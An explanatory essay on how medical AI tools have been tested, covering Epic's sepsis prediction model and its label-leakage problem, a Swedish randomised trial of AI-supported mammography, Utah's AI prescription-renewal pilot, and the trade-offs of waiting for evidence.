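Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than half of American patients, released a model to predict sepsis. The model is a fairly simple statistical formula that uses data from a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Hospitals that already used Epic's records could adopt it without buying a separate system, and hundreds did.

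Epic did not get FDA clearance before releasing its sepsis model. The model had been running for years when the agency issued guidance in 2022 that listed software that raises sepsis alarms among the products it regards as devices.

The first large independent test of the model was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with the condition.

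Epic had reported that its sepsis model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Part of the difference came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input.

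Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock, orders a blood test and starts antibiotics. At a quarter past two, the software processes these orders and raises the patient's score. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at three. Anyone who later checks the records will find a high score 45 minutes before the sepsis began and count it as a successful prediction, although the doctor had already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage. The orders could not have raised the score at one o'clock, when a warning would have helped, because the doctor had not yet placed them.

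*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays by leaving out more and more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | How often a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without | Share of sepsis cases that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 87% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 62% | 38% |
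| Only those before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 47% | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. The last row probably makes Epic look slightly worse than it is, because the software may score a patient without sepsis for days, which gives it more chances to produce one high score. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also reported very poor results in two Texas emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of cases with a median warning time of zero minutes.

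Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 study. Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed.

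Epic's better argument was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. If it takes ten minutes to check a patient, staff would spend a little over six hours for each such patient they found, which may well be worth it. But people tire of false alarms. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many.

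A small randomised trial also supports Epic's sepsis model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes how an emergency department in Cleveland showed staff the alerts for 285 patients and silenced them for another 313. The first group got antibiotics sooner and, according to Case Western Reserve University, spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors and nurses. The trial suggests that even a weak predictor can help if someone is ready to act on it.

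Epic had started developing a second version of its sepsis model before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reported that the new version used the international definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

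The changes worked fairly well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. When comparing a patient with sepsis to one without, the new version gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version. The new version's figure was 80% to 90% when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But false alarms remained common, and staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours.

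By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version of the model, but more than 100 still used the old one. Hospitals had quickly adopted a poor model and were slow to replace it, even though the same supplier offered a better one.

None of these studies shows that the first version killed anyone. It wasted busy staff's time and may have given some hospitals false confidence in a safeguard that hardly worked. Regulators or hospitals could have prevented much of this by asking for a test on scores from before treatment began. Many hospitals use such tools without testing them on their own patients.

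### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could safely replace some of that second reading. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI.

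In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In earlier results from the trial, this arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, detection rose from 60% to 71.1%.

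The most demanding test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, usually because of symptoms and whatever score the AI gave. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI (HealthDay, 2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is about 82 cancers against 93. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between numbers of that size, so a difference of 11 is weak evidence that AI prevented any. The researchers set out only to show that AI did not make screening noticeably worse, and they succeeded.

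The detection figures, which give the share of all known cancers that screening found, also need careful reading. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Adding the interval cancers gives totals of about 420 and 355, although two random groups of women should have had nearly the same number of cancers. Many of the extra 65 are probably cancers that AI helped radiologists find early, which is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. The next round of screening should help distinguish these possibilities, because if AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group.

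The Swedish trial provided much stronger evidence than Epic's internal tests because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. It took place in one country, so its results may not apply everywhere, and it has not yet shown whether AI reduces deaths. American clinics would save less work because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

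A few medical AI systems are allowed to act without a clinician. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result that no specialist has to check. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics.

Utah has moved faster with prescriptions. In January 2026 it began a pilot programme in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs and that doctors were to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah can waive its own rules for promising AI products. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*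 (2026), the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions against a doctor's judgement. How alarming this is depends on why the doctors disagreed and how often two doctors would disagree with each other about the same requests. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

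A review of 250 patients is also too small to rule out rare mistakes. Even if the doctors found no dangerous renewals, the 3/n rule would only support the conclusion that the rate of such renewals is below about one in 83. Dangerous drug interactions could be much rarer than that and still hurt many people once the system handled thousands of renewals. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require the AI to have access to a patient's health records, which might reveal some of those interactions.

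Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that 11 board members asked the state to halt it in March. The programme's five-member oversight board had no doctors on it. In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, but Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. Reviewing orders first is a sensible precaution, and patients who cannot easily see a doctor do need their medicines, but the state's reason for leaving out the licensing board is less clear.

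### The cost of delay

Patients can also die while hospitals wait for evidence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. If 10% of sepsis patients die, roughly the rate in the hospitals that tested Epic's second version, treating patients an hour earlier would save about one in 250.

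At that rate, even Epic's first model might have done some good. If its alerts had brought treatment forward by an hour for all 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, they would have saved about 0.7 lives at Michigan in ten and a half months. A hospital that tested the model silently for that long before using it might therefore have lost about one patient, and the total across hundreds of hospitals would be much larger. But this estimate assumes that the delay itself causes the extra deaths, and that staff respond to all of the almost 7,000 alerts. At ten minutes each, responding would take about 1,160 hours away from other patients.

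The Swedish results are a stronger argument against delay. Screening with AI found about 1,400 more cancers per million women than ordinary screening. Where that gain holds, radiologists without AI miss some cancers each year that they could have found, although nobody yet knows how many women will die as a result. The trial began in 2021, and the researchers published the figures on interval cancers almost five years later, partly because such cancers take up to two years after screening to appear.

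However, half of the women in the trial had AI from the start. The emergency department in Cleveland tested Epic's alerts the same way and needed only 598 patients. A hospital with a promising tool but not enough of the right evidence can often introduce it this way, so that some patients may benefit immediately while the hospital learns whether the tool works.

The objection to delay is more convincing once somebody has done a good trial. In February 2025 Britain announced its own trial of AI in breast screening, with nearly 700,000 women. It should show whether other AI products work as well as the one used in Sweden and whether the gains carry over to British clinics. If they do, some women outside the trial will have been diagnosed later because Britain waited for that extra certainty.
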